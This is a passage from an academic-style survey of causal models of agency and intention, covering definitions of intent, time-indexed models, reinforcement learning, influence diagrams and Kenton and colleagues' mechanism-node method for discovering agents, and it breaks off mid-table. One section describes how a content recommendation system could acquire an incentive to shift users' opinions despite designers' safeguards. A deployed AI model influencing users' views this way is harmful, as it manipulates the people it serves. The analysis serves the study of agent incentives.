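If the pleasure comes anyway, not smoking is better, so the smoker intends the pleasure. If the damage comes anyway, smoking is still better, so the smoker does not intend the damage. The last row is a tie, which would also pass the test. To keep the tie from making the damage count as intended, the definition considers only minimal sets of outcomes, meaning sets that would fail the test if any outcome were removed. Guaranteeing the pleasure is enough to pass the test, so the minimal set excludes the damage.

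The result is the same for Anscombe's other contradiction in this example. If cigarettes gave no pleasure, smoking would have a utility of −3 and not smoking would have a utility of 0. Not smoking would be better by 3, as it is when the pleasure is guaranteed, because the smoker's utility is a sum.

Sets of outcomes matter when an agent has several reasons for an action. Suppose the office worker gets the same pleasure and damage from smoking but also values the breaks at 4, so that smoking is worth 6. Not smoking would be worth 5 if only the pleasure were guaranteed and 4 if only the breaks were, which is less than smoking in either case. It would be worth 9 if both were guaranteed, so he intends both.

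Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on the alternatives to the action. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both outcomes. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money anyway.

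Under this definition, what an agent intends also depends on which variables the model includes. A student studies for good grades, which will lead to a job, and she values the grades and the job at 10 each. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the grades alone pass the test, and the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job. If the modeller adds a variable for the sense of accomplishment that comes with good grades, the definition implies that she does intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and they think causation does too.

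Ward and colleagues build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition but find a fault in its last step, which determines what values an agent intends for the variables it intends to affect. The definition selects the best value that the agent considers possible. By that standard, a video recommender could intend its user to fall asleep with the app running, if that maximized watch time, even though the recommender has no influence over the user's sleep.

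Ward and colleagues ask instead when the agent's policy makes the difference. Suppose a comfortable day in the heated room is worth 1 and any other day 0. Never touching the heater does worse than the policy H = 1 − W only in bad weather, so it would do just as well if comfort were guaranteed on those days. The person therefore intentionally causes comfort on bad days but not on mild ones, which matches von Wright's distinction between making something happen and letting it happen.

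All of this concerns what lawyers call direct intent. The law also recognises oblique intent, which covers side effects the agent foresees as almost certain. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) extends Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to include it. A smoker who was sure of the lung damage might intend it in this wider sense.

These definitions also depend on the agent's beliefs, which can be false. Compagno and Zennaro assume for simplicity that the agent knows the true causal graph. They say that a model of more complex or disputed systems would have to include the agent's state of knowledge, and they refer to Halpern and Friedenberg (2025), *Intents in Actions*.

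### Agents who do not maximise utility

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner work out what an agent would do by assuming that it maximises expected utility. Compagno objects that this explains actions by an ideal of rational choice, whereas Anscombe wanted to understand what people actually do. He thinks we must know someone's real reasons before we can judge whether their choice was rational.

Reversing the smoker's numbers shows that the objection is serious. If the pleasure is worth 3 and the damage −5, smoking is worth −2, and not smoking would be better even with nothing guaranteed. The definition then implies that a person who smokes anyway does not smoke intentionally and intends none of the effects. Yet many people smoke for pleasure while believing they would be better off quitting. One could reply that the pleasure must be worth more to them than they admit, but if we infer utilities from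 behaviour in this way, no behaviour could count against the assumption.

Ward and colleagues offer a second definition that does not need utilities. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it would change the agent's behaviour, and the definition again requires a minimal set. If the reluctant smoker would quit if a nicotine patch gave the same pleasure, then pleasure was the goal, even if smoking did the smoker more harm than good. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that maximises expected utility under every intervention and changes its policy only when the change strictly increases that utility. They also consider the behavioural definition more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent, but the reluctant smoker suggests that it can be useful even for agents that are far from rational.

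Both definitions still have trouble with Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it. Suppose the office worker goes out to smoke today only for the pleasure, and would think of a break only if the pleasure were guaranteed whether or not he went out. He would then still go out, but for the break. If the break were guaranteed too, he would stay inside. Both definitions therefore imply that he intends the pleasure and the break, although the break played no part in his decision today.

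Backup causes create the same problem for theories of causation. In a standard example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, but if she had not thrown it, Billy would have shattered the bottle with his. Suzy's throw is clearly the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Their definition correctly counts her throw as the cause by holding fixed that Billy did not throw.

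The same method works for the office worker. If we hold fixed that he did not think of taking a break, then without the prospect of pleasure he would have stayed inside. But this method treats his reasons as variables, each active or inactive when he acts, and identifies the one he acted on in the way we identify a cause. That is close to Davidson's view, and Compagno refuses to treat reasons this way.

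## Spreading the model over time

The loop T → I → H → T arises because one variable, T, stands for both the temperature the person reads and the temperature the heater then produces. The third option Compagno and Zennaro consider separates the two by giving every variable a copy for each time step. The previous temperature, T(t−1), influences the present heater setting, H(t), which influences the present temperature, T(t). No arrow points to an earlier step, and within a step the arrows run only from weather and heater to temperature, so the graph has no loop.

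### Dynamic causal models and treatment rules

A dynamic structural causal model has one endogenous variable for each quantity at each step, and each of these variables has its own random input. The functions stay the same from step to step, and they may use variables from their own step or from earlier ones. For the room without an agent, the equations are

- W(t) = U_W(t)
- H(t) = U_H(t)
- T(t) = W(t) + H(t) + U_T(t)

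Belciug, Ferreira and Assaad (2025), in *On Efficient Adjustment for Micro Causal Effects in Summary Causal Graphs*, point out that a model spread over time is a standard structural causal model with more variables. The usual rules for interventions, separation and counterfactuals therefore apply unchanged. This limits the claim that standard models cannot represent agents, because a standard model with dated variables can represent someone who reacts to the results of earlier actions.

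To add the person, the modeller applies a dynamic treatment, which replaces the heater's function at each step with a rule that uses only variables from earlier steps. Here, the treatment adds an arrow from T(t−1) to H(t). Dynamic treatments come from medical statistics, where Susan Murphy (2003) studied rules that adjust a patient's treatment over time. For example, a doctor might raise the dose at each visit if the patient's blood pressure is still too high.

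The modeller also has to choose the length of a step. The equation for T assumes that the heater warms the room within one step, which may be true if a step is an hour but not if it is a minute. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that causal graphs usually treat effects as immediate, although a college education, for instance, may take time to affect someone's skills and salary.

### Two runs in bad weather

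Suppose that the weather stays bad, so that W(t) = 0 at every step, and ignore the noise. The temperature then always equals the heater setting. Two people heat the room by different rules:

- On/off rule: H(t) = 1 if T(t−1) < 0.5, and H(t) = 0 otherwise.
- Gradual rule: H(t) = H(t−1) + 0.5(1 − T(t−1)).

The person with the on/off rule comes into a cold room, and the person with the gradual rule starts with the heater off.

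| Step | On/off rule: heater and temperature | Gradual rule: heater and temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.875 |
| later | keeps alternating | approaches 1 |

A solution of the undated equations is a state that would stay the same at the next step. In bad weather, the on/off rule changes every state, so those equations have no solution. The dated model shows how the state changes from one step to the next.

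Under the gradual rule, the distance from the target halves at every step, so after t steps it is 0.5^t. The room settles at T = 1. The condition T = 1 could not serve as the heater's equation in the undated model, but the dated rule can because it contains the previous setting, H(t−1). The dated rule also covers the case where an engineer holds the room at a fixed temperature, which required a list of constraints in the undated model. If the engineer holds the room at 1, the heater stays at its starting value, and if the engineer holds it at 0.8, the setting rises by 0.1 at every step.

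Even when the undated equations have a solution, the room may never reach it. The adjustable heater with the rule H = 9(1 − T) had exactly one solution in bad weather, with heater and temperature both at 0.9. Suppose the person applies this rule to the last temperature, using a heater that can only run between 0 and 1. When the room is cold, the person sets the heater to full power, which warms the room to 1. The person then turns the heater off, so the run is again 1, 0, 1, 0. A more cautious person with the same undated equations might turn the dial only a twentieth of the way towards 9(1 − T(t−1)) at each step. This gives 0, 0.45, 0.675, 0.7875 and so on, approaching 0.9.

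### Allowing for the heater's own warmth

The mistake in the on/off rule is that it treats warmth from the heater as a reason to turn the heater off. A person who knows how much the heater adds can subtract it:

H(t) = 1 if T(t−1) − H(t−1) < 0.5, and H(t) = 0 otherwise.

In constant bad weather this rule gives 1, 1, 1. If somebody lights the wood stove, the heater goes off at the next step. The difference T(t−1) − H(t−1) is the temperature the room would have had one step earlier with the heater off. The rule is therefore close to "turn on the heater if the room would otherwise be cold", and the modeller doesn't need to list the other sources of heat.

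How close it comes depends on how quickly conditions change. If there is no stove and each step's weather matches the previous step's with probability p, the room is comfortable in a fraction p of the steps. That is 90 per cent if the weather changes at one step in ten, but only 50 per cent if a new coin flip sets the weather at every step, as in the equations above. Compagno and Zennaro's proposal avoids this problem by assuming that the agent acts much faster than the random inputs change. They acknowledge that a model with time steps is needed where this assumption fails.

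### Reinforcement learning as a causal model

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding them for good results, already describe agents this way, usually with a Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action, and the action and the current state of the world determine a reward and the probabilities for the next state. In a partially observable process, the agent sees only incomplete or unreliable signs of the state. The agent's policy specifies the probability of each action given what the agent has seen and done so far.

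Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, show how to write any such process as a structural causal model. Its main equations are

- S(t+1) = f_S(S(t), A(t), U_S(t)) for the state
- A(t) = f_π(history up to t, U_A(t)) for the action under policy π

The observations, which include the reward, have equations of the same kind. In the heated room, the action is the heater setting, and the reward could be −|T(t) − 1|, which is 0 in a comfortable room and −1 in a cold one.

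Switching to another policy μ is an intervention that replaces f_π with f_μ and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Buesing and colleagues combine this with the three-step procedure for counterfactuals. They take a recorded episode, infer the random inputs that could have produced it, and compute how the episode would have gone under μ.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often the room would be comfortable if nobody ever heated it. Simulating the weather as a fair coin flip gives 50 per cent. But the weather was bad on three of the four days in the researcher's table, so replaying those days with the heater off gives 25 per cent. With a perfect model, the two methods would agree on average. Buesing and colleagues expect replaying to do better if the equations for the state are accurate but the distribution of the random inputs is hard to model.

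They tested this on a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player pushes three boxes onto targets in a ten-by-ten grid. At each step, every tile had a 90 per cent chance of appearing empty whatever was on it, so the program had to work out the layout from many observations. Replaying recorded games led to better evaluations of policies, and to better policies, than simulating new games. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) applies a similar method to simulated patients with sepsis. The method picks out cases where a learned treatment policy would probably have led to a very different outcome from the recorded one, so that doctors can review them.

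### Behaviour with and without the agent

Compagno and Zennaro object to a model with time steps mainly because it hard-codes the agent's action as a fixed policy. They say the model therefore cannot account flexibly for different actions on the same system, and does not distinguish how the system behaves by itself from how it behaves under an agent.

This is true of a model in which the modeller draws the arrow from T(t−1) to H(t) at the outset and never states what the heater does otherwise, but not of models with time steps in general. Compagno and Zennaro define a dynamic treatment as an operation that turns a dynamic model without the agent into one with the agent. The modeller can test the original model separately and apply other treatments to it, which is what they mean by causal grounding. They also prove that, in a simple case with two time steps, a dynamic treatment is an instance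 of the operator they propose instead, which they say has causal grounding. The work on reinforcement learning also supports this, since its purpose is to compare policies on the same system.

The objection still has some merit, because a decision process always has some policy and the formalism doesn't single out any policy as "nobody is acting". In Sokoban, one of the five actions is to do nothing, which provides a natural baseline. In the agentless model of the room, however, a coin flip decides whether the heater is on, while in a real empty house it would probably stay off. The modeller has to decide which of these counts as the system without the agent.

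### Several measurements in the right order

The researcher's table has one temperature per day, so it cannot show whether the heater responded to an earlier temperature. A model with time steps needs at least one measurement before the person acts and one after. Compagno and Zennaro require a model to work without time, which rules out this approach.

The formal version of the requirement is only that the rows of data be independent draws from one distribution. Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs*, distinguish the order of events within a row from the order of the rows. Days can be independent draws from the same distribution even though each day has a morning and an evening. A table with one row per day, recording the morning temperature (before anyone touches the heater), the heater setting and the evening temperature, would therefore meet the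 formal requirement.

On mornings with bad weather and a lit stove, the researcher can also use the extra column to see directly whether the heater follows the room temperature or the weather.

If all the data come from a single house, the researcher must also assume that the causal relations don't change over time. Belciug and colleagues consider this reasonable for a stable industrial plant or for a patient in intensive care over a short period. The assumption would fail if the occupants of the house changed their habits halfway through the log. With many houses, each measured several times, a weaker assumption is enough.

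Reisach and colleagues argue that causal graphs should always specify the times to which their variables refer. In their example, aspirin → headache, the missing arrow from headache to aspirin could mean that headaches never lead people to take aspirin, which is false, or only that the researcher measured the headache after the aspirin. Since causes precede their effects, two variables can form a loop only if at least one of them covers more than one point in time. In the heated room, T covers more than one point if it stands for the temperature both before and after someone uses the heater.

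This argument is convincing for the heater, but indexing the variables by time is not always practical. Reisach and colleagues concede that removing a loop this way requires finer measurements and can change what the model means. For stock prices or gene activity, where interactions are very fast, indexing by time may not produce a meaningful graph.

### How averaging brings the loop back

Researchers often simplify dated graphs. Assaad, Devijver and colleagues compare two ways of doing this in *Identifiability of total effects from abstractions of time series causal graphs* (2023). An extended summary graph has two nodes for each quantity, one for the present and one for the whole past, and never contains a loop. A summary graph has only one node for each quantity, so the arrows T(t−1) → H(t) and H(t) → T(t) become a loop between T and H. Different dated graphs can have the same summary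 graph.

If there are no hidden common causes and the causal relations stay constant, the extended summary graph and observational data are always enough to work out the effect of one quantity at one time on another at a later time. Assaad and colleagues show that a summary graph is enough only under further conditions. Much of the useful information therefore comes from distinguishing past from present, and less from the exact delays.

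The data in this comparison still have the time order that the graph lacks, but averaging over an interval longer than the person's reaction time removes it from the data too. Suppose the person with the on/off rule reacts every ten minutes, but the log contains only daily averages. On a bad day the heater is on half the time, so the averages are H = 0.5 and T = 0.5. On a mild day they are H = 0 and T = 1. The undated rule H = 1 − T gives the same values for an adjustable heater. A researcher could therefore conclude that the person sets the heater to half power and puts up with a lukewarm room, although the heater is never at half power and the room is never lukewarm.

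Averaging can also make feedback appear where none exists. According to *The Granularity Paradox* (2026), Tiao and Wei showed in 1976 that a delayed influence in one direction can look like influence in both directions once the data are averaged or summed over longer periods. A loop in coarse data is therefore poor evidence that an agent is reacting to something.

Reisach and colleagues describe a case in which averaging reverses an arrow. Aspirin relieves a headache two hours later, and a separate headache six hours after that keeps someone away from work. The average of the two headaches depends statistically on both aspirin and absence, but aspirin and absence are independent. This pattern matches a collider, so a standard discovery algorithm draws an arrow from absence to headache, even though the headache caused the absence.

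### Whether the model contains the goal

A fixed policy records what the agent reacts to, but not what the agent wants. Suppose the owner replaces the heater with a cooler that uses the same switch, so that T(t) = W(t) − H(t). In bad weather, a person following the on/off rule switches on the cooler, the temperature falls to −1, and the person leaves the cooler on for ever. Someone who wanted a warm room would switch it off. The policy contains no information about what the person would do if the switch had a different effect.

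A reward and a rule for choosing policies do contain this information. Let the reward be −|T(t) − 1|, and let the agent choose the policy with the highest expected total reward. The best policy with the heater is to turn it on in bad weather, and with the cooler it is never to use it. The reward is the same in both cases, so the modeller only has to change the equation for the temperature.

This also distinguishes the person who heats the room for comfort from the one who heats it to dry the laundry. If the first is rewarded for a comfortable room, the second is rewarded for dry clothes, and both incur a small penalty for heating, their best policies are the same until the owner buys a tumble dryer. After that, only the person who wants comfort should keep heating the room.

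Including a reward in a model is not enough to represent an agent's goal. In the equations of Buesing and colleagues, the reward is an effect of the state and the action like any other, and nothing indicates that the agent acts to obtain it. A researcher or an algorithm chooses the best policy outside the model by comparing policies. The reward must also make some policies better than others. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that if the reward is constant, every policy is optimal, so anything counts as an agent pursuing it.

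One way to bring the choice into the model is to describe how the agent learns. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) treats the policy as a variable that changes over time and depends on the previous policy, the last action and the last reward. The graph then has arrows from rewards to later policies but no loops.

For example, suppose a person remembers the last reward for each switch setting in bad weather and chooses the setting with the higher reward. With the heater, "on" brings 0 and "off" brings −1, so the person turns it on. After the owner installs the cooler, "on" brings −2, and the person stops using it after one very cold evening. The modeller does not have to rewrite the person's rule.

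But someone who had read the label on the cooler would not need the cold evening to learn what the switch does. That person's policy depends on the switch's effect, whereas the learner's depends only on the rewards the switch has already brought. Ånestrand derives a second kind of model for after learning has finished. In this model, the policy depends directly on the rule that produces the reward.

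## Decision nodes and mechanism nodes

A modeller can represent someone who reads the label on the cooler before using it by leaving the function for the switch blank, specifying what the person wants and knows, and working out the function from these. Decision analysts have long used such models, called influence diagrams. Compagno and Zennaro mention decision and utility variables in a single sentence, as a variant of the intention variable that they say has the same faults.

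### Leaving the rule open

An influence diagram contains three kinds of node. Chance nodes are ordinary variables, each with its own function. A decision node has no function, because the decider chooses one. A utility node is a number that the decider wants to make as large as possible on average. Arrows into a decision node show what the decider knows when making the decision.

In the heated room, the weather W and the temperature T are chance nodes, and the heater H is a decision node. The utility could be U = −|T − 1|, which is highest when the room is comfortable (T = 1). The arrows are W → T ← H and T → U, plus W → H if the person can see the weather.

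A decision rule specifies what to do for each thing the decider might observe. A person who sees only whether the weather is bad or mild has four rules to choose from. The table shows the average utility of each rule when the switch controls a heater and when it controls a cooler, if the weather is bad on three days out of four.

| Rule for the switch | Heater (T = W + H) | Cooler (T = W − H) |
|---|---|---|
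| always on | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| always off | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| on in mild weather only | −1 | −1 |
| on in bad weather only | 0 | −1.5 |

The best rules are to turn the heater on only in bad weather and never to turn the cooler on, the same rules the reward gave in the model with time steps.

The person acts to control the temperature, but the diagram has no arrow from T to H and therefore no loop. Such an arrow would mean that the person knows the final temperature before deciding whether to use the heater. Someone who reads a thermometer before deciding knows an earlier temperature, so the modeller adds a chance node for the temperature before anyone touches the switch and draws an arrow from that node to H. Compagno and Zennaro's argument about loops concerns an intention variable that responds to T, and it does not apply to a decision node.

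Once the person has picked a rule, the modeller can insert it as the function for H. The result is an ordinary structural causal model with the arrow W → H, like the model of a heater wired to an outdoor sensor. The model does not contain the calculation that selected the rule. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* makes the same point about game theory, where modellers traditionally leave the procedure for solving a game outside the model.

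An older proposal, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, uses decisions to define interventions. Roughly, a decision is a direct intervention on a variable if it affects everything else only through that variable. Flipping the switch would be a direct intervention on the heater if it had no other influence on the room. This definition depends only on the decision's effects, so it applies equally to someone who wants a warm room and someone who flips the switch for no reason.

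### Rules that respond to other rules

A modeller can represent the choice of a rule by making the rules themselves variables. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives every variable an additional parent, its *mechanism node*, whose value specifies how the variable depends on its other parents. The mechanism node of the temperature, M_T, might have the value "W + H" for a heater or "W − H" for a cooler. M_W is the probability of bad weather, M_U is the formula for what the person values, and M_H is the person's rule.

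Dawid had already added such nodes to causal graphs in 2002. According to Kenton and colleagues, he acknowledged that the nodes could be linked but did not consider those links. Later work adds the links as arrows. The arrow M_T → M_H means that the person would follow a different rule if the temperature depended on the heater differently. The graph now shows that the action depends on its goal, while the arrows between weather, heater and temperature still run from cause to effect.

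The arrows the model needs depend on what the person knows. If the person can see the weather, the best rule is to turn the heater on only in bad weather, however common bad weather is, so the model needs no arrow from M_W to M_H. If the person cannot see the weather, the best rule is to leave the heater on if most days are bad and off if most are mild, so the model needs the arrow.

Causal modellers usually assume that no such arrows exist. For instance, altitude affects air temperature, and the physical law connecting them is the same in every country, even though countries differ in altitude. Ordinary interventions rely on this assumption because they replace one variable's function and leave the others unchanged. Kenton and colleagues point out that the assumption fails for an agent's decision rule. The standard model went wrong when the owner sealed the windows because the heater's function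 still contained the old equation for T. The arrow M_T → M_H represents the dependence of the heater's function on that equation, so the modeller doesn't have to update the function by hand.

Mechanism nodes also help represent the smoker, who keeps smoking if the manufacturer secretly removes the pleasure from cigarettes but quits if the manufacturer announces the change. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* calls the secret change a post-policy intervention, because it is made after the agent has settled on a policy, and the announced change a pre-policy intervention. A standard causal model does not distinguish the two because it does not represent an agent choosing a policy.

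An influence diagram without mechanism nodes can hide such dependences. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to remove any incentive for content recommendation systems to shift users' opinions. Designers would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. In the influence diagram, no path leads from the user's later opinions to the reward, so the system seems to have no reason to influence them. But if the designers built the user model from past data, a change in how people react to recommendations would change how the model predicts clicks, and the system would adopt a different policy. Arrows between mechanism nodes show this dependence.

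When several agents respond to each other, the arrows between their rules can form a loop. In an example from *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm that sees only the worker's education then decides whether to offer a job. The job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard-working worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, and loses 1 if it rejects a hard-working one.

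Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. If the firm hires only graduates, everyone goes to university, and hiring graduates is worthwhile for the firm. If the firm hires everyone, nobody goes, and hiring everyone is worthwhile too. In both cases, neither side has a reason to change its rule, so the loop between the two rules has more than one solution.

A single person with a single decision creates no such loop, because M_W, M_T and M_U may influence M_H but M_H does not influence them. Kenton and colleagues define a model with mechanism nodes as a structural causal model whose variables fall into two groups. An acyclic structural causal model can therefore represent a person whose rule depends on a goal, but only if its variables include the rules and not just the weather, heater and temperature.

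### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues illustrate mechanism nodes with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) is the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not.

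A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The best decision depends on both the ice and the cheese:

| p | q | Chance of cheese heading right | Chance of cheese heading left | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

If the mouse knows about these changes, it adopts a different rule whenever either the ice or the usual place of the cheese is reversed. The graph therefore contains the arrows M_X → M_D and M_U → M_D.

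Now suppose an experimenter gives the mouse cheese on nine days out of ten, wherever it ends up. The mouse cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Since its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, changing the ice no longer changes its rule.

Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so the experimenter cannot use the same method to show that it is only a means to something else. But the mouse responds to where the cheese usually is only as long as its decision affects its chance of getting the cheese. If the ice sends the mouse left or right at random whatever it decides (p = 0.5), that chance is always one half, so the mouse has no reason to change its decision rule when the cheese's usual place changes.

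Kenton and colleagues call the arrow M_U → M_D *terminal*, meaning that it passes two tests. First, the decision rule M_D still responds to changes in M_U when U no longer affects any other variable, which shows that the agent values U for its own sake. Second, M_D stops responding to those changes when the decision D no longer affects anything, which shows that the agent adapts because of the decision's effects.

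### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues generalise from this example to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. A definition based only on what a system actually does might count the rock as an agent, because its behaviour is ideal for stopping the water.

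The definition leads to a procedure for finding agents by experiment:

1. For every pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all other variables fixed by intervention, change one of the pair, and check whether the distribution of the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. Apply the two tests to each arrow between mechanisms, and mark the arrow as terminal if it passes both.
3. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables.
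4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect their mechanisms.

In the heated room, this procedure can distinguish the person who wants comfort from the person who wants dry laundry. Let L be 1 if the laundry dries, with an arrow T → L. When the researcher replaces the heater with a cooler, both people change their rules. The researcher then provides a tumble dryer, so that the laundry dries at any temperature, and swaps the devices again. Now only the person who wants comfort responds to the swap, because the person who wants dry laundry has no reason to use either device. The procedure therefore labels T as the utility for the person who wants comfort and L as the utility for the person who wants dry laundry.

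If the researcher leaves the laundry out of the model, the procedure labels T as the utility for both people, a consequence Kenton and colleagues accept. When a model omits a utility, the procedure labels that utility's parents as utilities instead, and when a model omits a decision, it labels that decision's children as decisions. Whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility therefore depends on which other variables the modeller includes.

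Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each group of connected decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent and contains at least one of each.
- Agents maximise expected utility in every situation, whatever happens to the mechanisms.
- When several rules are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
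- Researchers can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way, and the agents can respond to this.

The first assumption fails if a person and a robot share the same utility, and the procedure then treats them as one agent. The procedure can also miss an agent whose action affects only another agent's utility. Such an agent may still gain from following a certain rule, because the other agent responds to that rule in a way that benefits the first agent.

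The second assumption excludes the reluctant smoker, who smokes even though quitting would be better by their own standards. The general framework of mechanism nodes is less strict. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* lets the modeller specify which rules an agent might choose in each situation, and these can include every rule within some margin of the best. But the proof for the discovery procedure covers only agents that maximise.

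The assumption about interventions is the hardest to meet in practice. The researcher with a table of weather, temperature and heater settings has not changed any mechanism and so cannot carry out even the first step.

### A heater that cools

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning is fixed after training and would adapt to the reversed heater only if somebody retrained it. In general, then, the training process is an agent but the trained policy is not.

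This definition is stricter than Compagno and Zennaro's minimal requirements, under which a thermostat would seem to qualify. It distinguishes whether a device regulates the temperature from whether anything would change the device if it stopped.

The difference between a thermostat and a person is less sharp than the example suggests. An engineer could build a thermostat that adapts to the cooler by running the device for five minutes, checking whether the room gets warmer, and reversing its rule if it does not. A person who doesn't know about the cooler will switch it on at least once. Whether a system adapts therefore depends on which changes the researcher tries, how long they last, and whether the system can detect them.

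### What it means to change a mechanism

It is less obvious what it means to intervene on a rule than to turn a switch. Kenton and colleagues explain it using repetition. Suppose that the mouse returns to the same three squares many times and can learn only from previous rounds. To intervene on a mechanism, an experimenter changes the ice or the cheese in every round and observes the mouse's choices once it has finished learning. To intervene on an ordinary variable, the experimenter changes a single later round, so the mouse has no chance to adapt. Measuring a rule exactly would take infinitely many rounds, but with people, it is often enough to tell them about the change.

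Mechanism nodes might describe the world or the modeller's beliefs. In statistics, a parameter node often stands for a quantity that the modeller is unsure about. An arrow between two such nodes might mean only that the modeller could learn about one quantity from the other. For example, someone who learns that a house has thin windows may expect its heater to run more often, only because the two tend to go together.

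Kenton and colleagues state the usual assumption of independent mechanisms as two claims, that changing one mechanism does not change another and that knowing one provides no knowledge of another. Their procedure tests the first claim, since the researcher would replace the windows and see whether the person's rule changed. Arrows established this way describe the world and not just the modeller's information.

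However, M_T → M_H also depends on what the person in the room believes. Someone who mistakes the cooler for a heater will follow the wrong rule. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* avoids this complication by assuming that all agents know the parameters of the game. Ward and colleagues instead apply their definition of intention to the agent's own causal model, so an agent that does not believe it can influence an outcome does not intentionally cause that outcome, even if its action brings it about.

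In the arrow M_T → M_H, M_T stands for how the heater works, which is settled before anyone touches the switch. The later temperature does not influence the person's rule. The arrow may still look like backward causation because the room warms up only after the person has turned on the heater, and Kenton and colleagues compare their definition with Scott Garrabrant's idea that agents let the future influence the past through their model of the future.

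### Agents with trivial goals

Kenton and colleagues treat utility as a variable in the graph. Jørgensen and colleagues instead define it as a function of the other variables. They give the example of two agents, one who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and one who wants as few. The two utilities always move in opposite directions, but neither causes the other. Their connection is logical, so causal arrows cannot represent it properly.

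Jørgensen and colleagues define a mechanism as an agent with a certain utility if, for every setting of the other mechanisms, it takes a value that a rational agent with that utility could choose. As with a constant reward, anything counts as an agent with a constant utility, even the rock in the pipe. They reply that this description leads to no false predictions, but to no informative ones either. They call an agent *non-trivial* only if its rule differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock always behaves the same way, so it is a trivial agent.

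This condition excludes systems that never change, but not constant utilities. Suppose a heater's switch rusts in a wetter climate, so the heater never comes on. The rule for the heater then depends on M_W. Any rule is rational under a constant utility, so the rusty heater counts as a non-trivial agent. Kenton and colleagues' tests do better, because they do not classify the heater as an agent. If an engineer redirects the heater's warm air outdoors, so that the heater no longer affects the room, the switch still rusts in a wetter climate, which means the arrow from M_W is not terminal.

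### Whether goals depend on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They mainly criticise a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it optimises for that goal.

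Rajcic and Søgaard test this idea on variants of the mouse example. If there is no cheese, every way of moving is equally good for getting it, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves just like one that is looking for cheese. If a stone replaces the mouse, it cannot move, and its behaviour is again as good as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and draws the mouse in whichever way it turns, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves just like one that does not. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that MacDermott and colleagues may already exclude the stone by proving that a system cannot be goal-directed towards a utility it cannot affect. They argue that whether this proof also deals with the black hole depends on how one formalises the example.

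The adaptation definition handles these cases better because it concerns what the system would do under other conditions. An experimenter can put cheese into the empty grid and see whether the mouse goes towards it. The stone will stay where it is. In the black hole case, the experimenter can make the outcome depend on the mouse's direction and check whether the mouse's behaviour changes.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want this particular piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. Someone who heats a room may want to be comfortable, to impress guests or to keep the pipes from freezing. Each possibility requires another variable and another experiment, and no list of variables is complete. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the problem becomes much harder when agents influence each other,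 because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

They are right that a researcher has to choose which goals to compare, and Kenton and colleagues say much the same about their labels. But once the researcher has chosen the variables, anyone can observe whether a person keeps heating the room after the laundry no longer needs it, so the results of the comparison are not subjective.

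### How the approach does on the seven requirements

The assessment in the table applies Compagno and Zennaro's list to one person with one decision. They did not make this assessment themselves, and they do not score models with mechanism nodes separately.

| Requirement | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal grounding | yes | Setting M_H to a coin flip restores the agentless model |
| State-awareness | yes | Arrows into the decision show what the person knows |
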